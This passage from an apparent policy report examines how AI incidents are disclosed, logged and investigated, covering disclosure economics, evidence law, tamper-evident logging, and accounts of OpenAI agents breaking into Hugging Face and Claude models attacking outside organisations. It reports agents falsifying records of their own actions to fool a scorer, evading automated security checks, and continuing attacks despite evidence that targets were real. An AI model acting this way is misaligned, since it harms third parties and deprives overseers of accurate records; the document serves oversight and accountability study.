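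- 40 with a genuine excuse, whose average level is 3
- 24 at levels 1 and 2 who could publish but haven't, whose average level is 1.5

Outsiders therefore rate silence at (40 × 3 + 24 × 1.5) / 64, or about 2.4. A free developer at level 2 would lower its rating by publishing, so the process stops with free developers at levels 1 and 2 staying silent.

Outsiders' ratings are correct on average but wrong for almost every developer. A level 1 developer gets more than twice the rating it deserves, while a level 5 developer with a genuine excuse gets less than half. Anyone who treated silence as proof of concealment would wrongly accuse five of every eight silent developers.

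The result depends on how common the genuine excuse is. If fewer than one developer in six had one, silence would look bad enough that developers at level 2 would publish too. An inconclusive test can also serve as an excuse. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes produce no clear result. He announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality, so buyers can't tell whether his silence means low quality or an inconclusive test.

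Disclosure is often possible but costly. In older models, every company pays the same fixed cost to disclose. If publishing cost each developer the equivalent of 0.6 of a safety level, a level 2 developer would end up at 1.4 by publishing and 1.5 by keeping quiet, so it would keep quiet. But Bertomeu and colleagues show that companies facing a fixed cost may still disclose everything if very bad outcomes are common enough. They also let the cost vary between companies, and even be negative where a company expects a penalty for silence. Allowing for this variation fits their sample of managers' earnings forecasts, which contained a lot of bad news that fixed-cost models would rule out. Penalties for silence may also partly explain why AI developers sometimes publish embarrassing results, since a developer that expects its staff to leak a finding may prefer to announce it first.

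### Why the excuse can be sincere

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had material removed from outsiders' reports, and a developer might have several legitimate reasons for doing this. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release reduces the company's future cash flows, and a frontier developer has plenty of it. A log of an agent's work may show how the developer trained the model, which tools it used and what it plans to release next. The developer would want to keep this from rivals even if the log showed the agent behaving perfectly.

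A developer may also withhold evidence for security reasons. Others could use the full record of a successful break-in to repeat it, at least until the victim has repaired its systems, and the record may contain the victim's passwords or customer data. The developer may also believe that publishing how it got a dangerous ability out of its model would help less careful developers do the same. That belief can be sincere, though people who think the developer is careless will find it hard to accept.

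Security excuses complicate the arithmetic above, which assumed that excuses were unrelated to safety. A model that can carry out sophisticated attacks produces more logs that are too dangerous to publish. Suppose the share of developers with a genuine excuse is still 40% overall but falls from 80% at level 1 to 60%, 40%, 20% and finally zero at level 5. Outsiders should then rate silent developers lower than before, at about 1.9, and developers at level 2 who are free to publish would now do so. Outsiders can therefore accept that every security excuse is genuine and still lower their estimate of the silent developers' safety.

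A general appeal to confidentiality shouldn't count for much, since it could justify withholding anything. An arbiter can ask whether the stated reason would apply equally to good news, and whether it covers the fact in dispute. For example, the design of a training method is a trade secret under almost any definition, but the date when staff first noticed an attack usually isn't, and publishing that date would rarely help an attacker.

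### Opponents and sceptical judges

Courts let opponents bring evidence against each other rather than rely on one party's candour, and rival AI companies might do the same for the public. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want may not need competition, because he can assume the worst about whatever a party leaves out, as Grossman's buyers do. If he lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition isn't generally enough. It can be enough when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when he is trying to advance their welfare. In other settings he needs both competition and scepticism.

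Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of the paper's results as saying that the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party with evidence wants people to know it. This condition can fail in AI disputes. If a developer's agents caused an incident, its rivals would presumably want to prove it, but they don't have the logs. Developers' interests aren't always opposed, either. A finding that a common training method produces deceptive models would hurt every company that uses it, and none of them would gain much by announcing it first.

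The sceptical judge has to know what evidence ought to exist before he can notice that some is missing, and few people outside frontier developers know what those companies record. Ordinary users are less demanding than Grossman's buyers. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can win users with signs of trustworthiness and with flattery, and so have little reason to provide evidence that users could check.

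A decision-maker can learn less from several informed parties than from one. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing evidence is costly, under some conditions each party discloses less because it expects the others to disclose more. Two AI companies that both know of a flaw might each leave the other to disclose it, to avoid the legal and commercial costs.

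Another argument for using opponents is that they have more reason to search for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers an investigator whose reward can depend only on the final decision. If he finds strong evidence for one side and then equally strong evidence for the other, the two cancel out, the decision-maker leaves things as they are, and he is rewarded as if he had done nothing. He therefore has little reason to keep looking after his first discovery. Two advocates who are each rewarded for winning don't have this problem, because each gains by finding evidence for his own side. However, each will also hide evidence that hurts his case, if he can.

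In a dispute over an AI incident, one advocate would argue that the developer's agents acted without instructions, and another, representing the developer, would argue that they were following instructions. The first would need nearly the same access to the logs as the developer's staff, because otherwise they would know only what the developer had made public, while the developer's advocate could know much more.

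### When a court may assume the worst

Courts have long applied the apple-buyer's logic as a legal rule. In the English case of Armory v Delamirie in 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones. When the goldsmith wouldn't produce them, the judge told the jury to assume the stones were the finest that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith showed otherwise. Concluding that withheld evidence is unfavourable to the party withholding it is called drawing an adverse inference.

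Modern American courts are more cautious about lost data. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and that can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge generally has to find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, and wasn't just careless, before presuming that they were unfavourable.

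The duty to preserve evidence usually begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be too late for AI logs. If a developer automatically deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, and an agent breaks into another company's system in April, the logs will be gone by the time the developer notices in June. The developer would have breached no duty and had no bad intent, so a court would have little basis for an adverse inference.

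Outside court, anyone can assume the worst about a developer that stays silent. But without a duty to keep records, this mostly hurts developers that keep them, because they can be caught withholding their logs, while a company that logs nothing can truthfully say it has nothing to show.

A fair rule would therefore have to specify in advance what developers must record and how long they must keep it, which should be longer than incidents usually take to come to light. It would also have to stop routine deletion as soon as staff suspect an incident, and cover training and internal tests as well as products on sale. A developer that broke such a rule would have no innocent explanation for the missing records, or would at least have to provide one.

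Existing law only partly addresses this problem. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), this requirement applies from December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Zhao and colleagues also note that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. It presumably wouldn't cover an unreleased model that escapes from a company's own test.

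When a company withholds evidence as a trade secret, an American judge can also order it to produce the material under restrictions, for example by letting only the other side's lawyers and experts read it. In the worked example, suppose that three quarters of the developers with a genuine excuse could show their evidence to a judge confidentially. Only 10% of all developers would then still have an excuse, free developers at level 2 would come forward, and the rating for silence would fall to about 1.7. Confidential inspection makes it harder for a bad developer to hide among honest ones and lets most of the honest ones clear themselves.

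### Proving one fact without publishing the rest

Cryptography offers some of the same benefit without a judge. The basic tool is a hash, a short string computed from a file by a standard formula. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and in practice nobody can make a second file with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of each day's logs while keeping the logs private. If somebody might guess the contents, the developer first adds a random number to the file so that nobody can test guesses against the hash. If a dispute arises later, the developer shows the log to the arbiter, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains, a match shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer published the hash.

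Developers can also chain the entries within a log. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling which tools an agent may use, each entry carries a sequence number and the hash of the entry before it, so editing or deleting one entry breaks the chain. Somebody with full control could still rewrite the whole log and recompute every hash. Only an outsider who holds an earlier hash can catch this, so a chain that the developer keeps entirely to itself proves fairly little. *NovaFabric* (2026) uses a trusted timestamp to make such rewriting detectable. *Mandato* (2026) proposes timestamps from providers that the EU recognises, because European law presumes that records timestamped this way are intact.

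The hashes have to form a public sequence with exactly one for each period. Otherwise a developer could commit to two versions of a log, one flattering and one accurate, and decide later which to reveal.

If the log is hashed in a suitable way, a developer can open a single entry and prove that it belongs to the log it committed to. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents by default and allows disclosure event by event, so an arbiter could learn what instruction an agent received at two o'clock without learning how the developer trained it. But if the developer picks the entries, it will pick the favourable ones, like Milgrom's salesman. The arbiter should choose which entries to open, or at least choose the period and open everything in it.

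A hash also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify, without trusting the operator, that its log is complete and unaltered. That seems right for decisions that pass through its checkpoint, but an agent that bypassed the checkpoint would leave no entry in the log.

Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write. In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao and colleagues narrow this to emails with attachments sent in March, under a named version of the firm's policy, and use three records: the agent's log, the approvals on an authorization server, and the deliveries at the mail gateway. One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server.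 If the server's log is complete, that one exception refutes the claim. Supporting the claim would require evidence about every email, but the firm lost an hour of server records in a storage migration, so nobody can say whether an email from that hour complied. "Our agents never attacked anyone" is a claim of the same kind, and the best independent records may belong to the network provider or the victim.

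Privacy law may require a developer to delete personal data from its logs, and a developer could use that requirement as an excuse to destroy evidence. *aiAuthZ* addresses this by erasing the contents of old entries while keeping their hashes and recording the erasure. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires any retention policy to keep enough of the chain for later checks. The contents can't be recovered, but the developer can't pretend that the entries never existed. A court considering an adverse inference would know which entries were erased and when.

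A hash doesn't preserve the log itself. If the developer destroys every copy, the published hash proves only that a file once existed. Escrow deals with this by giving a copy to a third party, who releases it under conditions agreed in advance. Software customers have long used escrow for source code, in case the supplier goes bankrupt. For AI logs, the trigger might be a court order or a serious incident. The developer could encrypt the copy and split the key between two other institutions, so that neither could read it alone. Escrow shows that the developer hasn't altered or deleted the log since depositing it, but not that the log was accurate or complete to begin with. It also gives thieves another target, and an escrow agent whom the developer pays has a stake in keeping the developer as a client.

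With a secure enclave, nobody outside the developer has to read the log. An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, which outsiders can check. The developer and its critics could agree on a program that reads the log and reports only how many times an agent contacted outside addresses. The signed output shows that the agreed program produced that number, but not that the developer supplied the real log, so the program should first check the log against a hash published before the dispute. Everyone also has to trust the chip, and in 2018 researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's enclaves in an attack called Foreshadow.

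*NovaFabric* cites earlier work on zero-knowledge proofs, which can show mathematically that a model achieved a certain test result without revealing its weights, the numbers that make it work. These proofs remove the need to trust the chip, though they take a lot of computing for large models. *NovaFabric* notes that both this work and an earlier scheme using trusted hardware certify models and test results but don't capture what an agent did during a run. Such a proof could help in a dispute over a benchmark score, but an arbiter who wanted to know why an agent broke into a company would still need the logs.

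## Who investigates an AI incident, and on whose terms?

When AI agents do damage, the company that built them usually decides who may read their logs. It can investigate alone, invite outsiders, or wait until a court or regulator demands the records. OpenAI invited outsiders after the Hugging Face attack, and METR published the conditions of the invitation along with its findings, so the case shows fairly clearly what a developer will share with an investigator and what it will withhold.

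In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents coordinated to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking ability.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, researchers at METR, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. According to METR, they agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

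OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could address seven questions about that period: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The question was fair because the test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into by the permitted method, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. But the answer could also shift some of the blame to somebody else's test.

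METR took no fee, only the free computing credit described earlier. It could describe the main terms of the engagement, but OpenAI had a redaction right, which let it remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which an evaluator says whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR states there that OpenAI removed nothing important apart from what the text points out.

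Beyond the removals, OpenAI also influenced the text by commenting on several drafts, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its own account of the attack, but METR didn't see that account until both texts came out on 26 August.

### The transcripts that were missing

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more, and on the last day a full copy of the agents' main message board. In its first draft, METR warned that it couldn't draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how much it hadn't seen.

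On the second visit, the investigators found a way to check whether the transcripts were complete. Some agent must have written each message, so complete transcripts would show it being written. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, 15 of them about the attack on Hugging Face, and could find the author of only three of those 15. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that METR's transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

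OpenAI had initially preferred to publish with a warning about the gaps, saying a full set would take much longer to assemble, and METR had been willing to do so. After its own check, OpenAI invited METR back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI selected the runs that had used the message board in the relevant week. METR could then trace well over 95% of the messages.

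The additional transcripts changed the findings considerably. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. It found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and thinks the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. If the inquiry had ended after two days, METR would have published without knowing that some of its evidence was false.

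Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead. It had searched for signs of the break-in, which is a sensible way to start, and its own calculation confirmed that most of the activity was missing. Still, METR could test the selection only because it had a second record to compare with the transcripts, which is how Zhao and colleagues recommend checking an agent's log.

METR also corrected part of the first public account. In July OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or the records of other agents' attempts.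 METR cautions that it had no time to check the classifications carefully and that the two motives were hard to separate.

### Was it independent?

Critics thought these terms far too restrictive for an investigation that OpenAI could present as independent. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and after 13 July they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The terms excluded both, along with OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack, and whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. The investigators also couldn't ask how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

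The investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers couldn't access it. To get through so many transcripts in a few days, METR relied on another OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Some critics argued that METR should have withdrawn and publicly explained why.

METR concedes part of this. Its investigators write that they were aware while working that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. This concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their conclusions on the seven questions.

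That admission is honest but hard to use, because METR doesn't identify the affected passages. The main counts and the sequence of events are probably the least vulnerable, since OpenAI's staff and the investigators had both worked through the same data. The tone and the choice of what to leave out are more doubtful. A reader can reasonably rely on METR's account of what the agents did during those days, but should be more cautious about the impression it gives of how well OpenAI behaved.

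The argument for accepting the terms is that refusing them would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. OpenAI had already disclosed the later break-in to its own systems in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, so METR's narrow scope didn't conceal it, but no outsider checked OpenAI's description of it. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* (2026), which is very critical of OpenAI, calls the attack fortunate in one respect, because nobody would otherwise have learned of the company's internal failures. It also warns that outsiders may never find out what happened inside OpenAI before and after the attack.

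The underlying disagreement is about what voluntary access leads to. METR calls the inquiry an excellent precedent and hopes that other developers will follow it. Its critics expect developers to copy the restrictions as well as the invitation, and to use the result to argue against compulsory investigations. Anthropic agreed to broader terms for the next inquiry, which is some early evidence for METR's view.

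### Anthropic changes its mind

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company stopped all its hacking tests and began to review 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

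This was quick and candid but incomplete, because the review had relied on an AI search that missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its hacking tests, and found nothing else as serious. METR's request for a full set of records had exposed the gap before METR investigated anything.

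Anthropic also withdrew its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models' instructions had wrongly stated that they had no internet access, and Anthropic reported that Claude mistook the real systems for parts of a simulation. It was also reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real.

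By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Its view had changed because of experiments in which researchers restarted the models at various points in the recorded runs and altered the evidence in front of them. Claude Mythos 5, which had released harmful software that 15 real systems installed, mostly kept going even when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same computer outputs without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model that had stopped on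 its own in July went on attacking in most of its reruns, so its earlier good behaviour may have been luck.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a conclusion that made its models look worse. But it already had the transcripts in July, and its first reading of them was more favorable. The July account even listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that they were more operational. Anyone who stopped following the story in August would have been left with the wrong explanation.

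The episode also shows a weakness in METR's work at OpenAI. METR's answer about the agents' reasoning depends largely on what the agents wrote while they worked, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic. METR couldn't test its answer in the same way because it had no access to the main model and so couldn't rerun it.

METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The terms differ quite a lot from those at OpenAI:

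| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week | Wide access, including transcripts from outside the incidents' dates |
| Staff | Nine researchers answered questions in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Running the models | Not the main one | Under discussion in July |
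| Findings | Out on 26 August | Apparently none by early November |

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. A few days later, the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covered the METR report and mentioned the investigation as a separate matter, without giving any results from it.

An investigator with wide access may still be unable to publish much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators stated their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

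### An open connection and a willing model

People who agree on what an agent did can still disagree about who was responsible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that a contractor called Irregular built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. In July Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two firms. It said neither had known about the connection and both could have checked the logs more thoroughly. Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

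Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as though the responsibility were its own, rather than simply blaming its contractor. But the word "misunderstanding" leaves unclear which firm had promised to close the connection and which should have checked. The contract or the two firms' correspondence might show this, but neither firm has much reason to publish them. Irregular makes its money testing models for developers, so it presumably has little desire to argue publicly with one of them.

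The misconfigured connection explains how Claude was able to reach real companies, but not why it attacked them. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly sealed network, but a more careful model would also have left the companies alone, so both faults were necessary. The British AI Security Institute reported a case on 4 August that helps to separate the two. In the institute's own test, staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions, which a misunderstanding about the connection can't explain.

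The fourth incident is harder to judge. The model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the test had no way to let it stop. It then looked for other routes and broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four incidents, based on a preliminary review. Anthropic may be right, but a test that an agent can't leave has a design fault, and someone other than the test's designers and their client should decide how much that fault contributed to the incident.

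### Whose agents were they?

In other cases the victim can't tell whose agents attacked it. A website's owner may see strange accounts and altered pages, but only the developer's logs can reliably connect them to a particular run of a particular model. Even the developer may not notice. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the agents' first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

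OpenAI did confirm that attack. A smaller victim may have to wait for a journalist to make an attack public. Reuters reported that rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, and it says in *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. If so, OpenAI already knew that its agents were responsible.

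OpenAI may have thought the episode too minor to announce. A defaced wiki is much less serious than a break-in at a company that stores other people's data, and a developer that published every oddity would make the serious cases harder to notice. But if so, OpenAI alone decided what counted as minor. It matters a great deal to the owner of a hijacked site to know who did it, because they can't complain to or sue someone they can't identify.

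A developer could also be falsely accused, because agents from several developers can use the same rented computers and a human attacker could imitate an agent's habits. To deny responsibility convincingly, the developer would have to show that none of its runs matched the activity, which again raises the problem of proving that its logs are complete.

### Who can demand the records

OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. Some public bodies can require access, but most of the new laws on AI incidents require developers to report them and don't give officials access to the developers' logs.

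California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

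The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have injured anyone, so under SB 53 much would depend on the deception clause. METR found that the agents often tried to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's, but very rarely wrote about hiding from people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that amounts to deceiving the developer. OpenAI would have had to decide this about its own agents before any official knew the issue had come up.

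From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It too relies on the developer to recognise an incident, so an official may receive a prompt report but be unable to tell whether it is complete.

The European Union has stronger powers over evidence. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself through a technical interface or the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But these duties apply to models on the European market, and OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research model not intended for production. Only about 5% of the agents ran on a publicly available model, so a regulator might establish its right to examine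 that 5% much sooner than the rest.

Some American bodies have older powers that don't depend on a definition of an AI incident. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and written answers before it brings a case. It mainly deals with unfair or deceptive business conduct, so it is better placed to investigate whether a company misled its customers about an attack than why the AI agents attacked. Criminal investigators can get warrants, but US prosecutors have wide discretion over which cases to pursue. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent files a complaint, and must charge the offender if an offence is plausible, which is too strong for the United States. Hacking laws also generally require a person who meant to gain access, so a developer whose agents surprised it may not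 have committed the offence.

A Senate committee can subpoena documents, but its hearings also depend on witnesses who come willingly. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified by invitation at a hearing on rogue agents in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). He told the senators that it was important for policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems have done. But METR hadn't investigated the excluded weeks, so a committee that wanted to know about them would have to ask OpenAI.

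### Finding the cause

In July, just before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own proposal for how AI incidents should be investigated. Developers would keep systematic records of cases where agents defied their users or developers, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder, the investigators would establish what the agents did and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's remedy would work.

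They would need much more access than METR got at OpenAI. They would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search its training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests a quicker, narrower inquiry first to give the public the basic facts. Its six days at OpenAI roughly fit that description.

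Even full access may not reveal a cause. Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single explanation. The bias appeared during training but didn't grow over time, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Extra training aimed at good behaviour seemed to reduce it. An outside team with the same access might also have reached an inconclusive result, but it could have confirmed that Anthropic had looked in the right places.

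A practical objection is that there are too many incidents to investigate each one if an investigation takes months and the time of a developer's best engineers. METR counted 44 across several companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Somebody has to choose the worst, and if developers choose, they can steer investigators towards the incidents with the most flattering explanations.

### How crash investigators use the manufacturer

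The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, has long had to work with experts who have a stake in the outcome. The people who know most about a jet engine generally work for the firm that built it, and that firm may owe large damages if its engine failed. The board keeps control of the investigation but makes the firm a "party" with a limited role, as it does with others such as the airline and the pilots' union.

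Parties send technical staff and can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The staff join groups led by board investigators, and each group collects the facts about one subject, such as the engines or the flight recorders. An engineer from the manufacturer can explain what a broken part should have looked like and correct a mistake in the group's notes. The parties can then submit their own views of the cause in writing, which the board puts in a public file. The board's staff do the analysis without the parties, and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

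Unlike METR, the board can also subpoena evidence and remove a party that breaks its rules. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a manufacturer has somewhat less reason to contest them line by line.

The arrangement hasn't eliminated the problem. In the late 1990s, after several very difficult crash investigations, the board commissioned a study from the research institute RAND. *Safety in the Skies* found that the parties' conflicts of interest could compromise an investigation, or appear to, especially when the cause was obscure and the potential liability large. It also found that the board's own staff were badly overstretched. It recommended that the board bring in more experts with no stake in the outcome, such as researchers from universities and government laboratories.

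RAND's concern makes sense because gathering facts involves choices. An engineer who knows which component is suspect can suggest testing another one first, and the rest of the group may not realise why. OpenAI's first 285 transcripts posed a similar risk without bad intent, because the company's view of what was relevant determined what the investigators could see.

If the Hugging Face inquiry had followed rules like the NTSB's, OpenAI's engineers would still have explained the logs and corrected factual errors, but METR, or a public body in its place, would have chosen the dates and the questions. OpenAI would have given its views on emphasis and tone in a public submission, which readers could compare with the report, rather than in private comments on a draft. Some redactions would have remained, because the NTSB also protects trade secrets. But the investigators would have decided which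 details were needed to support their conclusions, and OpenAI would have had to argue for each redaction.

The NTSB's job is easier because air crashes are hard to hide. A developer may be the only one who knows that its agents broke into something, so an AI board would first need a reporting duty that covers incidents without injuries. It would also need investigators who could read the logs without the developer's guidance, and such people are scarce.

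## Who decides that a capability threshold has been crossed?

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, rather than what it did in an incident, so someone has to decide whether the model has crossed it before any harm demonstrates the capability. OpenAI and Anthropic each make that decision about their own models, and neither company's procedure lets an outsider overturn it.

### How OpenAI rules on its own models

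The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier to follow, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. For hacking, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

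OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. The company decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and if a model gets such a score, staff can investigate further, for example by bringing in human experts. They write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, then decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

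A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, and the 2025 version told OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would be good enough. So there are two rulings to make, one on whether the model is dangerous and one on whether the safeguards suffice, and the same people make both. (Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so some of these details may have changed.)

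This procedure is better than an executive's hunch because the people who run the tests don't make the decision, and they leave a written record that the board can ask to see. But everyone in the process works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

### How Anthropic does it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depends less on fixed tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026 and has since been amended by Anthropic. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, and has to make a strong argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The policy gives senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto big advances in capability. The trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

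Of the parties in the procedure, the trust comes closest to being a judge without a financial stake. It can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one for the August 2026 report. METR reviewed part of that report at Anthropic's invitation.

Mowshowitz regards the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He concludes that readers mostly have to trust the company. This is a fair criticism, but a more rigid policy would have had problems too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) explains that by August the company's best task-based tests for automated research had become too easy, as the autonomy tests had before them. A rule that relied on those scores would have been useless within months, or would have led Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed on the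 basis of an easy test.

### Acting when nobody can rule a danger out

Both companies have sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when they couldn't show that it hadn't. In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. It hadn't determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High hacking capability, also as a precaution.

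Such a rule is justified because the two mistakes differ greatly in the harm they do. Suppose that needless precautions cause a developer a loss of 1 unit, and that failing to take necessary ones causes the world a loss of 19. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, precautions are worth taking when p × 19 is greater than (1 − p) × 1, or when p is above 5%. A developer that waited until danger was more likely than not would wait far too long. But the developer pays for the precautions, while other people bear most of the harm from a disaster, so its own calculation may give a different threshold.

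OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in hacking, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

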